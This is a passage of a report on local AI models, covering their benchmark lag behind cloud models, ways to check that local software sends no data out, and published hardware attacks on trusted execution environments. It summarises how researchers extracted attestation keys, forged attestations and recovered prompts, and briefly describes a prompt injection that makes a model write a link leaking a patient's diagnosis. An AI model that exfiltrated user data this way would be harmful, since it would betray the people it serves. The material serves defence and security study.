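The lag was longest when people judged the answers, but small models were gaining 125 points a year on that measure, compared with 80 for the leading models.

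The context of 8,000 tokens was rather short even then. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would enlarge the cache from about 6 to 15 GiB. That would leave room for only about 25 billion weights on the RTX 5090. Newer models with smaller caches have eased this problem.

Epoch AI's list of work on open models showed no newer estimate for consumer hardware at the end of October 2026, but its ECI data allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming GPU at four bits, scored 144.9 in the version Alibaba hosted in February 2026. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.8 in December 2024, and its o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025. The Qwen model was therefore 10 to 14 months behind, and about 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader at the time. Its margin of error runs from 141 to 151, which includes the 150 scored by GPT-5 from August 2025, so the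 true lag could be closer to six months. This is compatible with the 2025 estimate and gives no sign that the gap has closed.

### A laptop, a cluster and a data centre on one index

The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) is the easiest way to compare models of very different sizes. In version 4.1, half the score came from three tests of agents on office work, command-line tasks and banking. The rest came from tests of science, programming, factual knowledge and long documents.

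Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis moved all its published results to version 4.1.1 on 6 August 2026, and several useful scores date from the following weeks. Most scores in the table come from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The score for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

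| Where it can run | Model | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop or gaming GPU | Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 |
| Cluster of Macs | GLM-5.2 (753 billion weights) | 53 |
| Data centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion weights) | 53 |
| Data centre, or two large workstations | GLM-5.3 | 60 |
| OpenAI's cloud only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 |

A model that runs on a good laptop thus scored within a point of two open models 28 and 63 times its size. It also matched GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Claude Fable 5 in July and cost about five times as much per task as Luna.

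Qwen 3.8 27B has since lost its lead among small models. It ranks fourth in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, which is more recent and uses a different index. Qwen4 35B-A3B ranks first, followed by Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines. Inkling 2 Mini's score of 20 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index in November can't be compared with Qwen 3.8 27B's 52, because version 5 uses a different scale.

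The models that a laptop can run have improved greatly with no increase in memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the index score of the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law. But an index score isn't a quantity like a transistor count, so a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

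### Why a small model can disappoint

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can build many practice tasks that closely resemble a public test and train the model on them, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, which suggests that such tuning is fairly common. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

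High scores may also require a longer wait than a home user will accept. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 with its long reasoning and 37 without it, but wrote four times as many tokens to get the higher score.

Quantization lowers accuracy by a few more points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Going from 16 bits to eight lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and going from eight to four lowered it by about the same amount again. On graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. That was still slightly better than the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, so an owner with limited memory is usually better off with the larger model at fewer bits.

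### A million questions for local models

*Intelligence per Watt*, a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, comes closer than a lag in months to showing how often a local model will be good enough. They tested more than 20 local models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, and three leading closed models of October 2025 on 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and 38,500 harder exam questions.

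The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, handled 23.2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B handled 48.7% in 2024, and gpt-oss-120b handled 71.3% in 2025. Choosing the best local model for each question raised the figure to 88.7%.

Some of these models don't fit on ordinary machines. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b on a Mac with 128 GB of memory, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b fits on a gaming GPU. Across the four sets of questions, gpt-oss-20b averaged 66.7%, gpt-oss-120b 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.3%.

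Results varied widely by subject and difficulty. Among questions related to medical professions, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 48.0% of graduate-level exam questions. The model would probably explain a hospital letter well, but a doctor should not rely on it for a difficult diagnosis. In a sample of reasoning problems, about one in six was beyond almost every local model, and progress on those problems had been very slow since 2023.

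### Why nobody gets 88.7% at home

The 88.7% figure assumes a perfect choice of model for each question. The researchers gave every question to every local model and counted a success if any of them answered it correctly. A home user doesn't know in advance which model that will be.

This method can make even models that guess at random look good. If 20 such models answer a question with ten possible answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The effect in the study is smaller, because real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes. But it helps explain why the local models together beat the closed ones on some benchmarks, since the researchers could pick from more than 20 local models and only three closed ones.

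The chat results have a different weakness, because the test is poor at separating good models from very good ones. An answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. By this standard gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2% and GPT-5 only 81.9%, although GPT-5 was far ahead on the reasoning problems (82.9% to 65.0%). The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If it was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

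The questions were also short and self-contained. The researchers left out chat prompts of more than 32,000 characters, and nearly all the tests required a single answer. People who use agents, however, send them long files and expect them to take many steps.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of such work, with 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They compared the same open models on a Mac and on a server with eight data-centre GPUs. The best model, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server, and 14.2% and 16.4% of the GAIA tasks. The Mac took about 11 times as long.

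The researchers conclude that their findings carry over to agents, which is true of the comparison between machines. Moving a model to a Mac, with the quantization that requires, lowered its score by only about two percentage points. But the test included no closed models, so it doesn't show how far local agents trail the best agents. The best local setup failed at most of the tasks, which is discouraging for anyone who wanted to leave an agent alone with them.

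### Energy at home and in the data centre

Intelligence per watt is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws. It improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips. But it doesn't account for how long an answer takes. An iPhone 16 Pro had about seven times the intelligence per watt of a Mac running the same small model, but took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. Accuracy per joule, which the researchers also report, includes time, so it is a better guide to electricity use.

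Data-centre chips ran the same models more efficiently. NVIDIA's B200 delivered 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. A specialised chip from SambaNova delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times the accuracy per joule.

These tests ran one question at a time, which favors the Mac. When the B200 handled 64 questions together, its accuracy per joule rose by a further factor of 11 to 20. That made it almost 28 times as efficient as the Mac for Qwen3-8B. Saving energy is therefore a weak reason to run a model locally if the cloud runs the same model. The owner will hardly notice the difference in cost, though. Based on the study's figures, the Mac's GPU used about 4 watt-hours per question, or roughly a tenth of a US cent of electricity.

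### Sending only the hard questions to the cloud

A router is a program that decides which model should answer each question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. Their router could send each question to one of four small models on Macs or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, where the question shared a GPU with 15 others. They compared this with sending every question to the large model.

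| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The saving of 60 to 80% therefore requires a router that is at least 80% accurate. The researchers consider this realistic because earlier routers reached 70 to 85%.

Most of the saving comes from the smaller models, not the Macs, as the researchers acknowledge. A cloud company could run the same small models in its data centre and save even more energy. The simulation also assumes that every misrouted question ends up with the large model, so quality never suffers. A real router will sometimes send a small model a question that is too hard for it, and the user may not notice that the answer is wrong.

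Routing also reduces privacy, because even the perfect router sent 19.3% of the questions to the cloud. A clinic could make its router check for patient data first and keep any question that contains it on the premises, however hard it is. It could also send hard questions to an attested cloud service instead of an ordinary one.

### What a few months' lag means in practice

For many everyday tasks, it no longer matters that local models lag behind the largest cloud models. A model that explains a letter clearly remains just as useful when a more capable one appears. The investor Tunguz spent five weeks testing how much daily work local models could do without the largest cloud models, and concluded that they could do half. More than half of the nearly 1,500 logged requests were for scheduling, market research, summaries and email.

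For tasks at the limit of what AI can do, the same lag means a larger gap in ability between local models and the best closed models when progress is fast. The top score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At a steady pace, a lag of seven months would mean a difference of about 36 percentage points. If the best closed models improve faster still, the gap will widen even if the lag stays the same.

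Performance drops most on long agent tasks because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 37%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but a small difference on short questions can still become a large one over a long task.

AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven months behind on longer exercises, where it only matched a Claude model from November 2025. GLM-5.2 is itself far too large for a laptop. Today's local models are good enough for letters, summaries, drafts and small coding jobs, but someone who wants to hand over a day's work and get back a finished result still needs one of the best closed models. A local agent can attempt longer jobs if its owner checks the work every few steps, but this takes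 up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

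## Checking that a local model sends nothing out

When a local model explains a hospital letter, the letter stays private only if no program on the computer sends it elsewhere. Owners can check this in several ways, from running a five-minute test with the Wi-Fi off to using a machine that never goes online.

### What can open a connection

The weights cannot send anything out. Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp read them from GGUF files, which also contain the model's list of tokens and a description of its design. A GGUF file holds only data, unlike some older formats, which can carry program code.

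The program that opens the model file can connect to the internet, and so can its updater, its plug-ins and any tools it gives the model. With tools, the model can start a connection indirectly by writing a command that the program then runs. According to Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for llama.cpp's server program, the built-in tools can read files and run commands, and such a command could upload a file. The tools are off by default, and the manual warns against enabling them in untrusted environments.

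Software used alongside a local model can also send data out, which is easy to overlook. Weaviate, a database that can find relevant passages in a user's documents for a model to read, sends usage data to its makers by default. Since version 1.39.4, it also downloads a decorative banner from the company's website when it starts. One setting stops both. According to its *FAQ*, the agent program Open Interpreter keeps messages on the computer if the model is local, but still reports anonymously that someone has sent one.

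### What common programs send

The table shows what four widely used programs may send when the model runs locally. It draws on Ollama's *FAQ* and *Privacy Policy* (2026), LM Studio's policy (2026), updated on 19 October, Jan's *Privacy Policy* (2025) and the llama.cpp manual.

| Program | What it may send | Cloud models in the same program | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | App version, number of requests, details of model downloads | Yes | A setting that disables cloud models and web search |
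| LM Studio | App version, operating system and internet address when checking for updates; anonymised model searches | Yes, for paying users | Working offline after the download |
| Jan | Usage statistics, if the user agrees | Yes, if the user connects a service such as GPT or Claude | Tracking stays off until the user agrees |
| llama.cpp | Requests for model files | No | The `--offline` option |

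The three companies all say that they don't receive the prompts people give to local models. Independent evidence is limited. A rule from the security company Splunk, *Local LLM Framework DNS Query*, detects local AI programs on a company's network by the internet addresses they look up. Splunk attributes these lookups to model downloads, updates and telemetry (automatic reports on how people use a program). This fits the companies' accounts, but a lookup shows only which address a program looked up, not what it sent. Murtuza (2026) recorded the network traffic of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp for *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* but reports no findings from it.

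Choosing a cloud model by mistake is probably a bigger risk than telemetry, because it can send a whole document off the computer. For example, LM Studio's agent Bionic, launched in July 2026, lets users choose between cloud models, models on the same computer and models on another device.

Ollama can run models itself, but it can also forward requests to a cloud model, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers. Other programs normally reach Ollama at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, whether the model is local or in the cloud. A clinic that finds this address in a program's settings therefore can't conclude that its letters stay on the machine.

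A program's behaviour can also change between versions, so even a careful test of one version may reveal little about the next. In its 2025 policy, Jan names PostHog as its analytics service and promises to collect nothing without consent. An undated Jan page instead names Umami, which records each time the app opens, and doesn't mention consent. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Macs and Windows PCs and installs them when the user clicks to restart.

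### Six checks and what they miss

| Check | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the network and ask the model a question | That the answer came from a cloud model | Text that a program saves and sends later |
| Record traffic at the router | Large uploads during the recording | The content of encrypted messages, and anything after the recording |
| Block outgoing connections by default | Connections to addresses the owner hasn't approved | Data sent through approved addresses |
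| Run the model in a virtual machine with no network device | Direct connections by any software inside it | Files and text shared with the rest of the computer |
| Build the program from its published source and compare hashes | Secret changes to the finished program | Flaws and unwanted features in the source |
| Keep the machine offline permanently | All network connections | Data that leaves on a drive or with a thief |

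For the first check, the owner downloads a model, turns off Wi-Fi, unplugs any network cable, restarts the computer and asks a question. If the model answers, it must be on the machine. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists chatting, asking about documents and serving other programs as functions that work offline.

This test doesn't show what a program will send when the owner turns the Wi-Fi back on, and some local programs save a great deal of text that they could send then. Murtuza gave the same ten prompts to Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched their disks. LM Studio had saved every prompt and every answer. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line, but no answers. llama.cpp left prompts on the disk only if they were part of the command that started it, which the operating system saved in its command history.

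LM Studio also stores files that users attach, and these can remain after they delete the chat. A future update could upload all of this, even if the program passed the offline test months earlier.

### Recording traffic at the router

To see what a program does online, the owner has to let it connect while recording the traffic. It is better to record at the router than on the computer, where malicious software could tamper with the recording. The recording shows which addresses the computer contacted, when, and how much it sent. It also includes traffic from every other program on the computer, so it is easiest to interpret if the computer does little else. It does not include anything a laptop sends through a phone's hotspot.

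Most programs encrypt what they send, so an owner watching the traffic may not be able to tell an update check from a stolen diagnosis. Owners can sometimes read the traffic with a proxy, a program that decrypts outgoing data and passes it on. Ollama's FAQ explains how to route its downloads through a proxy and make the computer trust the proxy's certificate. But a malicious program could bypass the proxy or encrypt its data a second time.

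Even a long, quiet recording proves little about rare events. Suppose a program uploads data at random times, on average λ times a day. The chance of seeing no uploads in T days is

e^(−λT)

This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After 30 quiet days, the owner can therefore be 95% confident only that uploads happen less than about once every ten days. Even this assumes the program's behaviour stays the same. A program that starts uploading after its next update, or only when a certain name appears in a letter, can easily pass the test.

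### Why volume gives away stolen weights but not stolen letters

The amount of data that leaves a machine is still useful evidence for someone protecting a large model. An internet connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits per second can send 1.25 MB per second. Stealing the four-bit version of Muse Spark Open (493 GB) would take

493,000 MB ÷ 1.25 MB per second ≈ 394,000 seconds

or about 4.6 days. The owner has a reasonable chance of noticing an upload that long.

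Ten thousand words of private text take up about 60 KB, which the same connection can send in a twentieth of a second. The table compares several cases and shows how long each upload would take if the router let out only 1 MB a day.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open, 4 bits | 493 GB | 4.6 days | 1,350 years |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, 4 bits | 18.8 GB | 4.2 hours | 51 years |
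| 5,000 letters of 400 words | 12 MB | 10 seconds | 12 days |
| 10,000 words | 60 KB | 0.05 seconds | Less than a day |

A limit of 1 MB a day would make stealing either model impractically slow, but an attacker could still take a small clinic's whole archive in under two weeks, or sooner by compressing the text first. Volume limits such as the one in the SL5 draft therefore protect weights but not prompts. To protect prompts, the owner has to block all unapproved connections.

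### Blocking connections

A recording shows only what a program did during the test, while a block limits what the program can do even if its makers are dishonest or an update changes its behaviour. The owner doesn't have to predict how the program will behave, but does have to make sure the block works and stays in place.

Home firewalls usually stop strangers from connecting in but let programs connect out. An owner can instead block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. A firewall on the computer can allow the browser to connect while blocking the model's program, but malicious software with administrator rights could change its rules. A firewall on the router is harder for such software to reach, but its rules usually apply to the whole computer rather than to individual programs.

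Settings inside the program are weaker because they work only if the program follows them. llama.cpp's `--offline` option and Ollama's cloud setting therefore prevent accidents but not deliberate theft. llamafile, a single-file version of llama.cpp, can also run in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but *cli arguments* notes that anyone who starts it with `--unsecure` turns the sandbox off.

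Data can leave through any address the owner approves. If the owner allows connections to Hugging Face to download models, a malicious program could use the same site to upload letters to a stranger's account. Looking up an address can also leak information. A program could look up "diabetes.example.com", and whoever runs example.com would see the word "diabetes", so a strict block has to cover lookups too.

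Data can also leave through a link that the user clicks. Since version 1.39.4, for example, the documentation links in Weaviate's error messages have contained an identifier for the user's installation. This is harmless, and the identifier reaches the company only if someone opens the link. But a prompt injection attack could make a model write a link that contains a patient's diagnosis. Even if the firewall blocked the model's program, the browser would send the diagnosis when the user clicked the link.

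### Removing the network device

The owner can run the model in a virtual machine that has no network device. Programs inside the virtual machine then have nothing to connect through, even if they take complete control of it. They would have to exploit a flaw in the virtualization software to get out. The physical computer can stay online for other work.

The user still has to move the letter in and the answer out. A shared folder is convenient for this, but any program on the real computer may be able to read its contents.

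Containers can have the same problem. Murtuza points out that when Ollama runs in a Docker container, it keeps its data in a folder on the computer's own disk. Cutting off the container's network would not stop other programs from reading the prompts saved there and sending them out.

Isolation can also slow the model down, because software in a virtual machine or container doesn't always have access to the GPU. According to Ollama's FAQ, Docker Desktop for Mac doesn't provide this access, so the model runs on the much slower main processor. Ollama can use the GPU from a container on Linux and on some Windows setups.

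### Building the program from its source

An owner who blocks most connections may still want to check that a program is genuine. Anyone can read llama.cpp's source code, but most people download the compiled program, which someone could have altered. If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from the source and check that the result has the same hash as the download.

Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, now requires reproducible builds for most of its software. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that new packages that were not reproducible, and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible, would no longer enter the next release. Gevers said in a follow-up that there would be some exceptions. The rule matters for local AI because Debian distributes llama.cpp. In February, before the rule, Debian found that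 llama.cpp's package of examples was not reproducible on ordinary PCs.

A matching hash doesn't mean that the program is safe, because a perfectly reproduced copy has the same vulnerabilities as the original. Version 0.5.0 of llama.cpp entered Debian's testing area in September with 15 open security issues, according to Debian's *llama.cpp*. One of these could let a remote attacker run code on the machine if the owner had set the server to sleep when idle.

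Somebody also has to read the source code. Debian packaged about a dozen versions of llama.cpp between July and September 2026, and few owners could review even one, so most have to rely on other people to notice problems. Users can't check LM Studio's desktop app this way, because its source code isn't public.

This check therefore works best alongside a block. The comparison makes it less likely that the owner is running an altered program, and the block limits the damage a bad program can do.

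### A machine that never goes online

The strongest protection is a machine that never connects to a network. The owner removes or disables its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and never plugs in a network cable. The owner downloads the program and the weights on a second computer, checks their hashes, and carries the files across on a drive or disc. Some programs look for missing files online unless the owner turns this off. Users of vLLM, for example, can copy everything into its local cache and set the variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`, as the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* explains.

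A USB stick that carries files in can also carry data out. A malicious program could hide letters on the stick, and another program could upload them when the owner next plugs the stick into the online computer. Discs are safer if the offline machine's drive can only read them. A 25 GB Blu-ray disc has room for Qwen 3.8 27B at four bits per weight, but Muse Spark Open would need 20 discs. The owner can take answers out on paper, or on new drives that they inspect before connecting them to another machine.

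Installing updates takes more work on an offline machine, so known flaws may stay unfixed for longer. Attackers can't reach these flaws over a network, but a malicious file could still exploit them. Saved prompts also remain on the disk, where a thief or repair technician could find them unless the owner encrypts the disk.

A permanently offline machine suits a lawyer who wants to search old case files, but it can't run an assistant that answers email. For email, the owner can still keep the model offline by running it in a virtual machine with no network device, where it writes drafts. A simple program outside the virtual machine collects the mail and sends a draft only after the owner has checked the text and the recipient. This protects the mailbox much better than giving an agent free access, but it fails if the owner starts approving drafts without reading them.

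### Proving it to a client

The owner can do all these checks in person, but a patient or a law firm's client usually can't, so they need evidence from someone else that their documents stayed on the premises.

An auditor could examine the firewall rules, try to connect out from the model's machine and check that staff can't select a cloud model. The audit would show how the office worked on the day of the visit, but somebody could change a setting the next morning. Unannounced visits would help, but few clinics could afford quarterly audits like Apple's.

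The office could also use attestation. Many PCs contain a security chip that can sign a record of the software the machine started with, much as Apple's servers do. If this record covered the whole system, and outside experts had confirmed that the system contained no networking software, the client would have good evidence that this machine sends nothing out. Ordinary PCs usually record only the early stages of starting up, so the office would need a specially prepared system. The evidence would also depend on how well the chip resists tampering by the office, which has physical access to the machine.

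Even perfect attestation covers only one machine. It would still be valid if a clinic employee pasted the same patient letter into ChatGPT on another computer. Apple's service avoids this problem because nobody at Apple has another copy of the letter, but clinic staff need to read their patients' letters, so they always have a copy they could send elsewhere.

Signed logs are a third option. Murtuza recommends that the makers of local programs offer a log of every prompt, every answer and each time a model loads. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain from that point on. If the office sent its client a signed copy of the latest hash every evening, the client could detect later changes to earlier days' entries.

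But the office could keep things out of the log from the start, for example by doing some of its work in another program. Existing logs are even easier to manipulate. Murtuza notes that users can delete LM Studio's chat files and switch off Ollama's log. Ollama records the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true" when the owner turns off its cloud features, but anyone could type that line into a text file. A complete log would also create another copy of the client's confidential text. The office could instead log a hash of each prompt, adding random data before hashing so that nobody could recover short prompts by guessing.

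An audit, an attestation or a log can help show that a local model did the work, but none of them can show that nobody sent a copy of the documents elsewhere. Clients already trust the office with their documents, so they mostly need protection against carelessness, such as an employee picking a cloud model by mistake. A permanently offline machine, clear rules for staff and an occasional inspection are probably enough for that. Technical evidence about one machine won't resolve a client's suspicion that the office is dishonest.

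## Whether hardware can keep secrets from the person who holds it

The cloud company holds the machine in an attested service, and the customer holds it in a sealed deployment. In both cases, a TEE has to protect a secret from someone who can open the machine. Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access can defeat this protection for far less money than previously estimated.

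### Tapping a server's memory

A server's processor encrypts a TEE's data before storing it in the memory modules, so a device that taps the wires between them picks up only scrambled numbers. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server chips use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled numbers until the key changes. An attacker without the key can therefore see when a value repeats and gradually build a dictionary that matches scrambled values to real ones.

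Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this by encrypting data differently at every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that Intel gave up that method on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB; language models need the larger amount.

In autumn 2025, two teams published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap's board only reads the signals passing through it, while Battering RAM's board alters them so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says that Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace, so maintenance staff or a government could carry it out. Battering RAM affects only systems with DDR4, an older type of memory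 (The Hacker News, 2025).

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues, the team behind WireTap, extended eavesdropping on memory traffic to the newer DDR5 memory. The attack also works against the TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which AI services use. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but the team bought theirs second-hand for under $1,000. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out, the attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Whoever runs the server normally has that control.

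The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer who builds blockchain systems with TEEs. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects individual programs.

| Attack | Equipment | Time | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | A signing key for SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief access | Reading and writing inside SGX, and a way past AMD's fixes for an earlier attack |
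| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | A signing key for SGX and TDX attestations, and secret keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

### What one stolen signing key allows

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign an attestation for any software on any computer. They forged one with nonsensical software measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust rating. They also made one computer present another's genuine NVIDIA attestation as its own. This let them run a language model chat program that passed the check for NVIDIA's confidential computing but had no TEE protection.

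Forged attestations are a bigger problem than the loss of one server's secrets, because someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and set up a false server that users' devices would accept as genuine. They would still have to divert users' requests to it, which is difficult.

A customer with a sealed model has an easier task. The customer could forge the evidence that the developer's key service requires, receive the decryption key on an unprotected computer and copy the weights. The attacks in the published experiments defeated the same kind of check, although none was tested on a commercial sealed model.

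Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it had described the limits of this encryption in 2021 and would not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on recent server chips against address manipulation like Battering RAM's, but does not claim that this mode prevents eavesdropping on memory traffic. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its statement on the attack of that name. AMD also plans no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

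AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for another flaw that requires physical access, although AMD considered that flaw out of scope too. AMD probably made this exception because new firmware could fix the flaw, whereas fixing deterministic encryption requires new chips.

A cloud company usually owns the machine and also runs the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's design trusts the company as the machine's owner but not as the hypervisor's operator. This makes some sense in a large data centre, where an administrator could launch a software attack on thousands of servers from a desk, but an interposer attack requires someone to get past guards and open each machine. That reasoning fails in a hospital basement, where nobody the developer trusts is guarding the server.

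Attestation does not normally show where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone could run it at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Intel has designed a remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not yet available when that post appeared. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users accept only listed processors in places they know to be secure.

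Both remedies help the users of a cloud service but do little for the developer of a sealed model, because the list would have to include the customer's own server, and the customer could extract the key from it.

### Attacks that need only software

In 2026 several teams broke server TEEs using only the software that a cloud operator controls, so chip makers cannot dismiss every recent attack as physical.

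Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from language models running inside Intel TDX. Their attack, TDXRay, exploits the tokeniser, which looks up each piece of text in a table in memory. The operator cannot read the table but can detect which parts of it the program touches. Anyone who knows the tokeniser can work out the words from the sequence of lookups. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on preventing such leaks, reports that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals. Protecting the GPU does not help, because the leak occurs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything.

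Intel's threat model excludes leaks of this kind, which security researchers call side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* applies the same exclusion to AMD's chips. That leaves the companies that run the models to deal with the leaks. Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. They also built a tokeniser that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, and found that the extra time was small compared with inference. If an attested service publishes its software, outsiders can check whether it includes such a tokeniser.

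*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's chips that goes further. It exploits a setting that makes AMD's security processor work with out-of-date copies of data in memory. A malicious hypervisor can use this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, then read and change everything inside while the machine still passes attestation. The attack worked every time on two recent generations of server chips. AMD issued an advisory and accepted that its design should have prevented the attack.

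Tom's Hardware describes a related attack, Fabricked, in which malicious start-up firmware leaves the routing of memory requests unlocked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server chip, EPYC Milan. An attacker could therefore forge attestations for that chip without an interposer.

### How far Apple's safeguards go

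Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Intel TDX on Google's servers, so TDXRay and TEE.fail are both relevant to it. But Apple's devices also check the software around the protected virtual machine, so they should reject a server on which an administrator has installed a program like TDXRay. The same check makes TEE.fail harder, because that attack needs a modified operating system.

Apple's second root of trust and its hardware ledger should also prevent someone from impersonating the service with a key extracted from a server bought elsewhere.

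Other safeguards limit the damage from ordinary software flaws. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input, reads incoming network data in its own isolated process, and frequently restarts the shared inference software. None of these safeguards physically stops someone from fitting an interposer to a genuine server. Apple still depends on Google's guards and on the random spread of requests across servers for protection against a Google insider. The whole arrangement protects much better than a TEE alone, but it requires a secure building, so a developer cannot copy all of it into a customer's server room.

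### Sealing a model inside a phone

TrustZone, a feature of the Arm chips in most phones, divides the device into a normal world, which runs the apps and the main operating system, and a small secure world. Software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to hide a language model's weights from the phone's owner and from malicious apps.

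A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 GB at eight bits each, too much for most phones to reserve permanently. But loading it for each session would add 11.6 seconds to the wait for the first token, because the phone has to start the inference program, clear a continuous stretch of memory, read the encrypted file and decrypt it. TZ-LLM shortens this wait by decrypting later layers while the early ones are already processing the prompt, which is possible because a model always uses its layers in the same order. If there is room afterwards, it keeps some of the early layers in secure memory for the next session.

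The second problem was the phone's AI processor, which ordinary apps also need. Without it, prefill took 164 seconds for a 512-token prompt. Moving the processor's whole driver into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. Wang and colleagues left most of the driver outside and put only about 1,000 lines in the secure world, enough to start and protect the model's own jobs.

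Tests on a small development board compared the system with an unprotected version that used the same loading method. Protection lengthened the average wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and the test. It slowed decode by 1.3% to 4.9%, which few users would notice.

TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, which they expect future hardware to deal with. Anyone who tapped the memory could read the weights directly, without needing TEE.fail's dictionary. Phone makers often mount the memory directly on top of the processor, which makes tapping harder than in a server with removable modules, but a well-equipped laboratory could probably do it. TZ-LLM therefore suits a small model that a company wants to protect from casual copying.

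### Disguising weights from the GPU

A gaming PC's GPU has no TEE, and the main processor, even if it has one, is too slow to run a large model. Researchers have therefore tried to split the work between them. The TEE gives the GPU disguised weights, the GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE removes the effect of the disguise from the result.

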